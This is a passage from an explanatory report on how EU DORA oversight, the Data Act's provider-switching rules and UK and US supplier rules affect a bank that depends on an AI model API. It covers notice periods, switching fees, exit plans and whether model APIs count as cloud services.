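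Designation would not give a bank a right to continued service. The overseer can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. If a supplier refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months. The total is at most about 0.5% of a year's turnover, or €50 million for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. The overseer cannot impose these fines on a supplier for ignoring a recommendation. It can carry out inspections outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority does not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over US cloud companies.

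Designation can force a bank to leave a supplier. A designated supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, or financial firms may no longer use it. Under Article 42, a national supervisor can also, as a last resort, order firms to suspend or end their use of a designated supplier that has not dealt with serious risks. The bank's exit plan should therefore list an order from its supervisor as one of the reasons to leave.

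Third parties caused a third of the ICT failures covered by the first annual report under DORA, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). In November 2026 the European Central Bank warned that AI was concentrating financial firms' activities among a few US suppliers. It recommended that firms map their dependence on AI and cloud companies and prepare fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

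### The Data Act's switching rules

The Data Act's switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025 and cover "data processing services", mainly cloud services. Article 23, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, requires providers to remove commercial, technical and contractual obstacles that stop customers from switching to another provider, moving to their own machines or using several providers at once.

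The customer must first give notice, and the contract can require at most two months. The provider then has up to 30 days to complete the switch and must keep the service running meanwhile. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider must explain why and may take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the transition once. After the transition, the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data before the provider erases it. A bank that gave two months' notice on 1 March 2027 would begin the switch by 1 May, normally finish by 31 May, and be able to collect its data until at least 30 June.

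The contract must list the data the customer can take, as Mondaq's *Data Act deep dive* notes. For the fraud-review bank, this should include the payment records it sent, the model's answers and the associated logs. The list does not include the provider's trade secrets, so the bank can't demand the model's parameters. A fine-tuned model is a harder case, because the bank's training examples changed parameters that belong to the provider.

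Providers may charge for switching only what it costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing. The ban covers fees for moving data out, but not ordinary service fees or penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. Providers can still charge a customer that uses two providers at once for the cost of transferring data between them, so a bank that keeps a second service running as a backup saves less than one that leaves for good.

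In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would relax some of these rules for contracts signed by 12 September 2025, if they cover custom-made services or are with smaller providers. A bank with an older contract should check the current text before relying on a right to switch.

### Whether a model API counts as a data processing service

The Act's definition covers services that let customers draw on shared computing power over a network on demand. The computing power must be "configurable, scalable, and elastic", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 Questions About the EU Data Act*. Customers must also be able to start and stop using it quickly, with little effort or help from the provider.

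A model API meets much of this. The bank shares the provider's GPUs with other customers, can send ten requests or ten thousand without asking anyone, and pays by the token. It can choose a model version, change settings and often reserve capacity. The API may fall short on what the customer is buying. The Commission's guidance gives music streaming as an example of a service outside the rules, because the customer wants music and not computing resources. A provider could argue that the bank likewise wants answers rather than computing resources.

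According to Oxford Law Blogs, whether the Data Act's switching rules cover a generative AI service depends on the kind of service. An API that a business can configure and build into its own software is probably covered, because it seems closer to a cloud platform than to music streaming. A chat subscription with few settings is less likely to be covered. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) warns that its answers are not authoritative, so a court could still decide otherwise. The bank should write the switching terms into its contract so that they apply however the API is classified.

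The new service must also be of the "same service type". According to *Data processing services and provider switching*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, this means that both services must have the same primary objective, main functions and service model. Two general language-model APIs probably meet this test, but a general API and a specialised fraud-scoring product might not.

Even with a full right to switch, the customer has to do most of the work of replacing a provider. The official explanation of the Data Act, quoted in DATUREX's *Recital 85*, describes switching as "a customer-driven operation" that involves extracting, transforming and uploading data. The old provider does not have to make another company's model produce the same payment decisions.

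The Data Act's switching rules limit the notice that a customer must give, but they do not apply when the provider ends the contract, as OpenAI planned to do with Cursor. To prepare for that, a bank needs the notice and transition clauses that DORA requires, and a company outside finance has to negotiate its own.

### The UK and the United States

The UK has a similar system for critical suppliers, but the Treasury decides which ones to designate. The first four, designated from 13 July 2026, were units of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (UK Government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). None was a specialist AI developer. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*).

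British regulators can make and enforce rules for the designated companies, a stronger power than issuing recommendations. They also signed an agreement with the EU authorities in January 2026 to cooperate on oversight. But the FCA's *Critical third parties* says firms remain responsible for their own supplier risks, so a British insurer still needs an exit plan for an important outsourced service. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, expects the plan to cover both an orderly departure and a "stressed exit" after a supplier fails.

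US banks have more freedom over how they prepare for losing a supplier. In June 2023 the three main federal bank regulators issued joint guidance on managing suppliers, from choosing one to ending the relationship. It advises banks to consider whether they could move the work to another supplier or do it themselves, but it does not have the force of law. Examiners can still criticise a bank for poor risk management, so a bank that relies on one model should expect to explain what it would do without that model.
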